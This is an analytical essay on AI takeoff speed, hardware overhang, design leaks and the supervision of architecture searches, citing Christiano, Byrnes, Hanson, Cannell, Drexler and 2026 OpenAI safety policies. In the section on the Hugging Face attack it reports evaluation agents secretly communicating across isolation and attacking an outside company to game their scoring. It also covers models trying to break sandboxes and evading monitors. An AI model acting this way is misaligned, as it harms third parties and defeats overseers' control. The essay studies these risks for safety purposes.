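The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it). He argues that a slightly worse version of a valuable technology usually comes first, because it is valuable too. If an AI that can run a company alone is worth billions, one that can do half the work is also worth a lot, and someone will sell it earlier. By the time the better one arrives, the economy will have adjusted to the worse one. He forecasts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

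He applies the same reasoning to the advantages machines have over people, such as speed and ease of copying. Before AI reaches human level, builders will run many fast copies of a mediocre system to make up for its weaknesses, so these advantages will already be in use when a better system arrives.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have invented them years earlier, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also argues that the new learner would differ from a language model, which acquires a lot of human ability early by imitating text. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better. Early versions of the new learner could therefore be too weak to sell, even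 if the final version was extremely powerful. Byrnes adds that for takeoff to be slow, something must hold the learner back after it has become impressive, and he can't see what that would be.

AlphaZero is weak evidence for this. As Cannell points out in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Go is a tiny world that a small network can model completely, and AlphaZero played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. The real world is much harder to model, and practice in it is slower. The history of the transformer also fits Christiano's view better. The transformer was probably the largest architectural improvement in recent AI, but about five years passed between the first language models built on it and GPT-4. The public could use weaker versions in between. But part of the delay came from building data centres and training experts, and both would already be in place for a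 new design.

Gradual progress also reduces the risk only if people recognise the significance of the early versions. They might not if the design's advantage, like the transformer's, appears mainly at large scale.

### Insights and details

Even a sudden advance need not put one small group far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the economist Robin Hanson's debates with Yudkowsky about this, held in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to go from unremarkable to far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or hours. Hanson thought the chance of this was small, but large enough to justify having some people work on it.

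Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. If a few insights and an early start were enough to overtake the world, this team should have had a chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

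Hanson made the same argument about minds by comparing them to cities. New York is productive because of millions of particular arrangements between people and businesses, and nobody could beat it by building a city with a better street plan in the desert. A city works mostly by "getting lots of details right", and Hanson thought a mind does too. On his view, a machine with a clever architecture but little knowledge would start far behind a civilisation that had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years.

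Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain as humans but contribute nothing to science, so a small difference in architecture can matter more than any amount of knowledge. By 2011 he was describing the brain as less complicated than Windows Vista, and he guessed that building an AI would take about ten more major insights. Hanson answered that language had let humans accumulate knowledge over generations. He argued that the rest of humanity would outcompete a group of people with slightly better brains who were isolated in a forest.

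Language models have since given both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, but a fairly simple learner trained on text has worked much better. This favours Yudkowsky, who thought Cyc was hopeless. But Hanson also said that machines would somehow have to inherit what was in people's heads, and training on human text is a way of doing that. His argument is now less reassuring about the danger from a small group, because a new learner could be trained on the same text. It would still lack knowledge that people rarely write down, such as much of what it takes to run a chip factory.

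Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and smaller when competitors can easily learn what the winner did. A short design would probably meet both conditions, so it could put its discoverer far ahead, but only until someone else found out how it worked. A complicated design would be less likely to produce a sudden lead, but the lead could last longer.

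### The hardware overhang

A new design would be more dangerous if the computers to run it at large scale already existed. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined an argument that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060, because computers would overtake the brain and the software would follow within two decades. The paper considered what would happen if the software took longer, and Sandberg summarised its answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

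If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little capacity for extra copies. Progress after that can go only as fast as people make more hardware. If software limits AI, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or a much larger or faster version. Existing computing power that a new design could use at once is called a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) added that a software mind can move to faster hardware, whereas a human brain runs at a fixed speed.

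Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual. They thought software might well be the limiting factor. Since 1970, hardware had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Adding people doesn't always speed up research either, because some experiments depend on the results of others. They thought 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten years.

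Since then, AI has developed more like their hardware-limited case, with developers training leading models on some of the largest computers available. But those computers could become the overhang for a more efficient successor. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4. Suppose a new design needed only 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach human level, which is one rough estimate of the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime. The same budget would pay for

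5 × 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 1,700 training runs

The chips could also run copies of the trained system. If Grok 4's training had taken 100 days, its chips would have performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Cannell takes a human lifetime of learning to be about 10⁹ seconds. If the new system used 3 × 10²³ FLOP over that time, and needed no more to work than to learn, one copy at human speed would need 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The chips could therefore run about 190,000 copies. The results depend heavily on the compute needed for training:

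| Assumed training compute | Training runs for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 25,000 | 2.9 million |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (the example) | 1,700 | 190,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Cannell's low estimate) | 500 | 58,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Cannell's high estimate) | 5 | 580 |

Even if one of these estimates is correct, running many copies doesn't guarantee a large increase in ability, because copies make similar mistakes and can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Someone could instead use all the compute to train one larger system. If it followed the Chinchilla scaling law, 1,700 times the compute would allow about 41 times as many weights and 41 times as much data, which would cut the error due to limited size and data to roughly a third. Nobody knows whether a new design would follow that law. Current chips might also be poorly suited to it,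 since engineers have optimised them for multiplying large tables of numbers.

The people who find the design might also not be the ones who own the spare computing power. One reader of Byrnes's scenario estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. A small group could afford that, but not the 1,700-fold increase. To scale up, it would have to raise money, sell the design or steal computing time, any of which might attract attention. A large AI company that made the same discovery could scale it up within days.

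### Limits to a takeoff within days

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues against a takeoff within days, starting from the limits of existing hardware. An AI that somehow took control of a million high-end chips, more than he thought existed at the time, would have about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If training a human-level system took 10²⁶ FLOP and each further step took ten times as much as the last, a week would not be enough for even one step. If human level took only 10²⁴ FLOP, Cannell allows perhaps three steps in a week, although his own figures give about two and a half. The AI would also have trouble getting that many chips. He estimates that only about a tenth were available to rent, and training across computers worldwide might be very inefficient.

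The AI could get around these limits if it found much more efficient software. Cannell thinks a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, because evolution and human researchers have repeatedly arrived at similar neural networks. A reader objected that the same reasoning would have ruled out the human leap over other animals. Cannell replied that this leap came from language and culture, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and that such a transition can happen only once.

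This is a strong argument against takeoff in hours or days if training a human-level AI needs as much compute as Cannell thinks. It is weaker against Byrnes, who allows up to two years and starts with a design that needs far less compute. The supply of chips has also grown considerably since Cannell wrote. Two readers of his essay expected a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months, which his hardware limits don't rule out. He also named developments that would make a fast takeoff more plausible, including much better methods for training across distant computers and evidence that matching the brain takes compute near the low end of his range.

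### Leaks and theft

A short design is easy to copy. The nanoGPT program is about 25 kilobytes, small enough to email. If a few ideas account for most of a design's power, an employee could also remember them and explain them to a new employer. Byrnes expects that once the right ideas are public, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. If his compute estimate is right, each group would need only a few chips and a few weeks.

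Someone who steals a design still has to train a system from it. A thief who wants a working system immediately has to steal the trained weights, and a simple architecture doesn't make those any smaller. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes and would take about 47 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, as would 350 gigabytes of weights from a very complicated architecture. Simplicity therefore mainly makes the design easier to steal. Low computing needs make stolen designs and weights easier to use.

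If leaks gave several groups the design at about the same time, none of them could easily use it to dominate the others. But all of them would have to use it safely, and a group that feared falling behind would have a reason to skip tests. Careful behaviour by most groups might not be enough to prevent a disaster. For illustration, if each of 20 groups independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

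### What the design does not reveal

People could read every line of a short design and still know very little about the trained system, because nearly all its complexity is in the weights. Anyone with the same code, data and starting values could in principle compute the weights again and still not know what the system would do with them, just as someone who knows Rule 110 usually has to run it to find out what it will do.

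This gap would matter less if people had good reason to expect trained systems to have the goals their makers intended. A design search may select systems with the wrong goals, a risk raised in the work on mesa-optimisation, and tests may fail to reveal them. Many AI safety researchers also argue that an AI with almost any ambitious long-term goal would have reasons to gain resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both would help it reach that goal. Together, these arguments supply the missing step in premise 6 from a powerful system to a dangerous one.

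Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. He expects general ability to come from a growing collection of specialised services, including services that develop new ones. A translation service could draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would end when it had translated the text. It would have no use for more resources or for staying switched on. Separate tools for proposing, building and testing systems could likewise speed up AI research without any of them needing to rewrite itself.

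Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. Discovering a general learning algorithm would not immediately produce a system that could do everything, because the system would still need time, data and computing power to learn each skill. He thinks AI services would become very capable before anyone built a dangerous general agent, and that people could use these services to defend against one. He acknowledges that the services could also help people build such an agent, and that malicious people could misuse them directly.

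Byrnes thinks a sufficiently good learner would make most of this specialised development unnecessary. People can learn to run a restaurant without engineers adding a restaurant module to their brains, and he expects the same of a general AI. So far, developers have mostly trained general models and used them both for limited tasks, as Drexler hoped, and as agents that pursue a task for hours or days. Whether giving a general system a limited task also limits what it does is partly an empirical question.

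### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models by running tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later investigated what some of the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

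Many of the agents had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The records show that agents recognised it was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. They divided up the work, with one agent coordinating much of it, and some risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

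This weakens the hope that giving a general system a limited task is enough to keep it within limits. It also shows that copies can sometimes cooperate much better than they did in the small experiments on teamwork, at least when they share an aim and can pass on what they learn. People couldn't have relied on the agents to police one another, either. More than half of those that communicated joined the attack, and their decisions weren't independent, because they ran on a few models and read the same messages.

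The incident does not show that a simple architecture caused the behaviour, because Wijk and colleagues studied only what the agents did and had no similar group with a more complicated design for comparison. The agents that communicated were a small share of those OpenAI started, so 700 out of 1,200 is not an estimate of how often a typical agent would join an attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and did not examine earlier incidents during training. The agents appeared to be trying to pass a test, which is a far more limited aim than taking over the world.

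One of the investigators gave a more alarming personal assessment in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. That warning supports Christiano's expectation that less capable versions come first, since people saw the behaviour in systems they could still stop. But it was a warning about language models, and if Byrnes is right, the first dangerous system of a new kind might give no warning.

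### Whether a simple design could be safer

Simplicity could also reduce the risk, because safety researchers would have to understand one short learning rule rather than thousands of separate mechanisms and their interactions. They could run controlled experiments on small versions of the system and perhaps prove something about how it learns. If the rule resembles the brain's, as Byrnes expects, they can start now by studying how the brain's innate circuits give rise to human goals.

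A shared design would also make solutions easier to reuse. A reliable way to give one copy good goals would probably work for the rest. One of Byrnes's readers remarked that a shared design can spread a success as well as a failure. With many unrelated designs, researchers might have to solve the problem separately for each, and could miss one.

But copies share mistakes as well as solutions. A flaw in a design that everyone uses would appear everywhere at once, and asking one copy to check another might not reveal it. Understanding the learning rule also wouldn't explain what the system had learned. In some respects, a complicated system can be easier to supervise than a single large network because it has more places to inspect. Drexler points out that if engineers build a system from separate components, they can limit the information each one receives and inspect what passes between them,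 even when they don't understand how the components work inside.

The case for safety through simplicity therefore depends on people having time to study the design before they scale it up. They may have years if the design needs a lot of compute, and a short learning rule could make it easier to study. But if it needs little compute and enough chips already exist, others can scale it up before that study is finished. The most dangerous combination is a short design that needs little compute, gives few early warnings and has goals that nobody knows how to set. Language models have short published designs, but they need a great deal of compute and have given warnings. No existing system has all four properties, and the argument that a future system will have them still rests largely on Byrnes's guesses about how the brain works.

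## Supervising the search for working designs

People will have time to study a new design only if nobody scales it up first. Premise 7 is that someone should therefore supervise the search itself. A less intrusive alternative is to let people search freely but test each finished system before release.

### Why a final test may come too late

A final test protects people only if the system cannot do harm before the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

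Failing the test doesn't eliminate a design, because it may already have leaked, and its developers can change it slightly and submit it again. If each system with the wrong goals independently has a 3 per cent chance of passing, and a search submits 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent.

Existing rules mostly apply late in development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages risk under Californian and EU law, covers models that it has released and some that it uses internally, so it does not cover a design that exists only as code and a few small test networks.

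### Supervising an imagined search

Suppose a company has language models propose 2,000 network designs a week. It trains each one with 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes a single chip about three hours. It retrains the best 20 with 10²¹ FLOP each and the single best of those with 10²³, then uses that design for a product that takes a little over 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The search uses about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 1.4 per cent of the final run's compute, and anyone who monitors only the final run will miss all of it.

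Supervision could begin with what the search rewards. If the company scores designs only on ability, the search might gradually replace reasoning that people can read with reasoning that they can't, because a network that loops over its own hidden state can reason without writing anything down. Supervisors could keep designs with unreadable reasoning out of the next round. Adding readability to the score would be riskier, because the search might then find designs that only look readable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has a similar rule for training, under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the people or programs monitoring it.

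Supervisors could also decide which candidates the company builds. Nobody can read 2,000 proposals a week carefully, but a filter could pass designs that rearrange familiar parts and flag those with, say, a new learning rule. If one design in 2,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 90 per cent of dangerous designs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, reviewers will see about 100 false alarms for each real one. They could check 100 designs a week, but they might stop taking the alarms seriously. If the filter is a language model, it may miss the same dangers as the model that proposed the design.

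While candidates train, supervisors can limit their compute and what they can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation that the company's strongest models keep trying to break. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are supposed to pause the work. In that hour, 10,000 chips can perform 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than Byrnes guesses a human-level learner would need for all its training. If he is right, an alarm might come too late, and supervisors would have to set a compute budget beforehand.

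Small-scale tests are useful only if they predict results at large scale. Suppose design A's avoidable error is x^(−0.05) and design B's is 1.2 × x^(−0.10), where x is compute as a multiple of 10¹⁹ FLOP. In the first round, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, B's error is 20 per cent higher, so the company will probably discard it. But B overtakes A at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, B's error is 0.30 and A's is 0.50, and A would need about 26,000 times as much compute to match B. Training every candidate at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP as well would add only 11 per cent to the first round's compute and might reveal that B's error falls faster. Real results are noisier, and a curve fitted to three small runs may not hold over a millionfold increase in compute.

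The company should therefore have to meet conditions before each increase in scale. Several companies already have such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short, and tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The size of the step between tests also matters. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post about an early version of its rules. That would be about 20 tests between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the imagined search covers the same range in three jumps.

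OpenAI set a real condition of this kind in August 2026, when it delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. During the delay, the company used smaller training runs to check its safeguards and collect evidence about the model's behaviour.

Finally, outsiders need records that the company can't alter. These should include the designs that the search rejected, since one of them may be a B. But an archive of every promising design is worth stealing, so having inspectors read it on the company's premises would be safer than publishing it.

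### Testing designs in closed simulations

A small or weak system may behave well only because it can't do much harm. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposed testing what a design would do with power without giving it real power. Developers would raise agents of that design in a closed simulated world, which he calls a simbox, and judge the design on intelligence and altruism.

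The agents would spend their whole lives in the simulation and would have no concept of a computer. Their world might run on magic instead of technology, so that testers could see whether they were inventive. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would look more like Minecraft or, eventually, reality. In the final test, the agent that won power over its world would choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back and ruling forever without them. Human judges, who could also inspect the agents' thoughts, would score the choice. The agents would never learn their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

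Cannell thinks a mind can't do much without knowledge. He thinks Einstein would most likely have been a farmer or a nobody if he had grown up in a village in 400 BCE. A design that would be dangerous if it learned from the internet could therefore be harmless in a simbox. Testers would also control what leaves the simulation. They might take only a score from a risky agent, and they would release a whole agent only if its promise clearly outweighed the danger.

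He thinks developers might need only one extra training run. If they would have made 20 runs anyway, they could make those in simulation and then one more outside, which would add 5 per cent. This assumes that developers learn as much from simulated runs as from ordinary ones, and that the learner starts out ignorant. Language models learn from human text, which is full of references to computers, simulations and AI testing, and removing them all would make the models much less useful. Simboxes are therefore better suited to the brain-like learner that Cannell and Byrnes expect.

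Cannell worries more about agents' religious beliefs than about their escape. An agent that believes a god will reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind, so observers can learn little about its goals from its behaviour. He suggests designing worlds where agents don't believe that a god judges altruism.

But even sincere altruism in a simulation may not persist outside it. In the coin experiment, agents kept their skills but missed the coin once the researchers moved it, and going from a village to the internet is a far bigger change. A simbox could give developers good reason to reject a design if its agents are selfish, but much weaker reason to trust it if they are kind.

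### Compute thresholds

Governments can't easily follow a company's experiments, but they can ask how much compute a model took to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can contest the presumption. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In the imagined search, only the last run would exceed the EU's threshold, and none would exceed California's.

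A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as designs improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then what takes C FLOP now will take C/rᵗ after t years. With a threefold improvement each year, 10²⁵ FLOP becomes

10²⁵ / 3⁵ = 10²⁵ / 243 ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

after five years. The published estimates of r differ widely, partly because they count different kinds of progress.

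| Basis for the rate | Improvement per year | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper guess for core algorithms since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 | 2.5-fold | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The example above | 3-fold | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
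| MIRI's low estimate | 16-fold | 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60-fold | 1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

The highest rates surely can't last five years, because they would reduce the compute needed to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one modern chip can perform in about ten seconds. But a single year at MIRI's central forecast of 20-fold would reduce 10²⁵ FLOP to 5 × 10²³. The lower rates are averages, and one discovery could bring several years' progress at once. The transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage at large scale exceeds five years of improvement at threefold a year.

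Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up. With threefold progress each year, the threshold would fall to 3 × 10²³ FLOP in just over three years. One of Byrnes's readers put the cost of that much computing at about $200,000 in 2025, so the rule would by then apply to a great many universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

### Limits on research and publication

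MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require advance reports of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, training on consumer hardware, and kinds of AI beyond current machine learning. Inspectors would interview researchers, and the agreement would protect whistleblowers.

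This formally covers every stage of the imagined search, including the choice of designs to try, but the smallest projects could still escape notice. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring could reach Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. The owners would have to report the run, but inspectors would probably learn of it only if somebody told them.

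Researchers could instead agree not to publish dangerous designs. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Two graduate students trained their own version within about six months, using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had withheld the trained weights but published enough about the design for others to copy it. An agreement would have to cover the design itself, and a short design leaks easily. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from finding flaws, although even a short delay could help if safety researchers used it well.

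### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Another approach, long used in aviation and nuclear power, requires the developer to show that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They draw on this older practice to criticise the versions proposed for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) would extend safety cases to development, including design and training.

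A developer has to prove different things about a system as it grows. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted even though it could cause one. In the imagined search, developers could probably argue that the 2,000 small networks are unable to cause a catastrophe. They probably could not argue this for the last run, and would have to argue from controls or trustworthiness, using evidence from smaller networks that may behave differently.

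On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models gain unexpected abilities as they improve. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the terms:

- Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
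- The senior reviewers include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- The company stores agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and gives auditors enough access to check the argument.
- If a new problem undermines the argument, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

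In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought this would be far better than existing practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried that it relied on listing known risks, and he wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if something blocked it. The guidelines also leave a gap for premise 7 because they cover only frontier RL. The first rounds of an architecture search, which train thousands of small networks from scratch, would fall outside them. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

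Outside evaluators could check whether a company follows such rules. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

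In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi complains that the terms are narrower than the pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers. METR will first study one large RL run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the internals of networks, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Their published assignments don't include the search for new architectures either.

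In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. Whichever side is right, supervision from inside depends on the company, because the people doing it can lose their access when they lose their jobs.

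### Limits based on perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way around the problem of shrinking thresholds. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

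Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals e^L, where L is the average loss in the Chinchilla law. GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 gives about 7.0. Because perplexity measures the result of training, a limit on perplexity doesn't weaken when designs need less compute. Developers track loss during training, so they could stop a run at the limit.

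On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

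InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its proposed limits. A more basic problem for premise 7 is that a new kind of learner might not predict text, and so would have no perplexity to measure. The proposal suits successors to today's language models much better than the design that Byrnes fears.

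InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours before OpenAI's post. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. These steps are significant, but so far they depend on companies choosing to take part.

### Objections to supervision

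Supervisors may never see the research that matters most, because a few people with a short program and some ordinary chips leave little trace, and inspectors can't watch every laptop. Supervisors may still be able to catch the scale-up, which takes a large cluster, a lot of electricity and usually outside funding. That could be enough if the design becomes dangerous only at large scale. If it is dangerous on ten chips, supervision might still delay the large companies, which employ many of the people most likely to find the design, but it couldn't guarantee much.

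Limits on compute might also push researchers towards the efficient designs that are hardest to control. A company that can't do larger training runs has more reason to make each run more efficient, but companies already have strong reasons to do this because compute is one of their main costs. A limit would also make it harder to discover designs whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with scale. But if a limit restricts training while factories keep making chips, it adds to the hardware overhang available to anyone who breaks the limit. A limit on training is therefore safer if it is combined with some control over chips.

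Nobody knows what an early version of a dangerous design looks like. The filter in the imagined search caught 90 per cent of dangerous designs, but that figure was an assumption. Real supervisors would have no examples to learn from, and reckless researchers could use a list of suspicious features to decide what to try. Supervisors could respond by requiring developers to prove safety, so that an unfamiliar design stays small until someone explains how it scales. That would delay many harmless designs. The delay seems reasonable for the handful of candidates that reach the later rounds of a search, but it would be hard to justify for all 2,000.

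Supervision could also concentrate power. Whoever decides which designs may grow will see the best ones first, and could block rivals or use the designs in secret. Large companies might write standards that only they can afford to meet. In its November proposal, OpenAI treats competition as a safeguard against concentrated power, and argues that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. Letting several bodies stop a run, but giving none of them the right to use the design, could reduce the danger. thezvi wants many people to hold a veto, including board members and technical staff. But giving more people a veto means more people know the design, which makes a leak more likely.

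Finally, limits on research would suppress useful work. More efficient designs make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools as well as for people who would misuse it. Some safety research would suffer, because it is hard to study how the brain's innate circuits give rise to human goals without studying how the cortex learns. Supervisors could protect most of this work by exempting small experiments. But if the dangerous design needs very little compute, people will find it in those exempt experiments.
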